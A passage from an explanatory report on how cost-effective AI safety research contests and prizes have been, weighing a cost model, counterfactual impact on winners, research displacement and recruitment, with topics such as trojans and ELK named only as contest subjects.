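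The most important assumption is how much entrants change direction. After the contest, the model moves 2 per cent of the research done by entrants other than engineers to trojans, a subject it treats as ten times as relevant as the standard one. This raises the average relevance of their work from 5.05 to 5.15, a difference that would be very hard to detect in anyone's list of papers. If most of the contest's benefit comes from this lasting shift, a shift of only 0.8 per cent would put the scientist ahead of the contest.

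The cost of the scientist matters just as much. If the scientist cost $150,000 instead of $500,000, the same 84 research years would come to 560 per $1 million, well above the contest's figure. Other assumptions already favour the scientist, who is assumed to be ten times as able as the average researcher and to do nothing relevant to safety without the funding. But the scientist's benefit ends when the funding does, while the contest's continues for decades. Those later benefits count for less because the model discounts research by 20 per cent for each year of delay.

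The social event ranks first because it cost about $15 per attendee and attracted professors, each counted as equal to ten scientists or a hundred doctoral students. Anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes counted as attending. It is doubtful that such a party yields as much research as 150 scientists working for a year. The event also couldn't grow much, because a conference has a limited number of professors to invite.

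The Center for AI Safety acknowledges most of this. It says that it gave many of the inputs only a moment's thought, and that reasonable disagreement about relevance could change the results more than a thousandfold. It had also run the programmes it was assessing. A funder can still use the model to see which decisions deserve attention. The hypothetical contest is about 25 times as cost-effective as the real one, almost entirely because its subject, AI systems that avoid seeking power, is assumed to be ten times as relevant as trojans. If that judgement is even roughly right, the choice of topic affects cost-effectiveness far more than reducing the prize would.

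### Would the winners have done the work anyway?

The best evidence comes from AI Alignment Prize winners who said what they would have done without the prize. Garrabrant's taxonomy had sat in his drafts for months, about a fifth finished, and he thought he probably would not have completed it otherwise. He said the prize also got him writing in public, which led to his later posts. Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 for a research agenda, said she would have written it much later or not at all, because she normally published only work with new theorems.

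These recollections come from people who had just received money from the organisers, and other evidence points the other way. Four of the six winners in the first round listed a research institute as their employer. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave Kosoy her award partly because the essay explained the reasons behind research she was already doing. One reader remarked that all the winners he could identify either worked on alignment full time or had support that left them free to do so. Turner replied that he didn't fit this description, because he had been studying molecule design and worked on his idea in his spare time, for five to ten hours a week. But he had also used the idea in an internship application and a statistics project, so the prize was not his only reason for working on it.

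Contests with narrower tasks probably caused more new work. Hardly anyone outside ARC had thought about the vault problem before January 2022, so most of the 197 proposals would not have existed without the contest. Inverse Scaling entrants had to build at least 300 examples in a set format and show how models of different sizes handled them, which few people would have done otherwise. Entrants to SafeBench and the AI Worldviews Contest could submit work that also had another purpose. The essay on interest rates appeared in January 2023, two months before the AI Worldviews Contest formally opened, though after Open Philanthropy had said it was coming.

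Work on contest entries may displace other research. A doctoral student who spent 30 hours on the vault problem, for example, might otherwise have spent them on a different alignment project. Rethink Priorities argued in its study of a billion-dollar prize that a prize mainly moves existing researchers from one problem to another unless many entrants come from outside the field. That shift may be worth paying for if the new problem is better, but the funder should compare the two problems instead of counting every hour as a gain.

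### Answers, recruits and attention compared

Contests have worked best on small questions whose answers someone can check. They have produced data sets, safety tests and working attacks that other researchers went on to use. Their record on large questions is weak. No entry solved the vault problem, greatly changed Open Philanthropy's views or changed how the world is governed. A funder with $50,000 therefore has much stronger reason to ask for a test of one specific failure than to ask how to make AI safe.

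Evidence that contests recruit researchers is promising but mostly anecdotal. The mathematician Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round of ELK awards, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By 2025 he was an AI safety researcher at Anthropic and gave one of the opening talks at the event for gpt-oss winners. Another entrant persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on the problem with them, and the friend later became a research resident at Anthropic. Marks and the friend might have entered the field without ELK, since alignment research was growing quickly. But if the contest brought in even five researchers who would otherwise have done something else, it paid about $55,000 for each, a small fraction of what Myers found it cost to change a biomedical scientist's direction.

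Contests attract attention, but it can be brief or confused. Four-fifths of the AI Alignment Prize's entries came in its first two rounds. ELK was a main topic of conversation among young alignment researchers in Berkeley for about two months, with weekend retreats devoted to it. One participant guessed that at least 100 people, and quite possibly more than 500, had engaged with it. The participant thought that many of them never understood how ELK's vault problem fitted into the wider task of making AI safe, and saw some merit in the complaint that the contest had left people thinking less independently.
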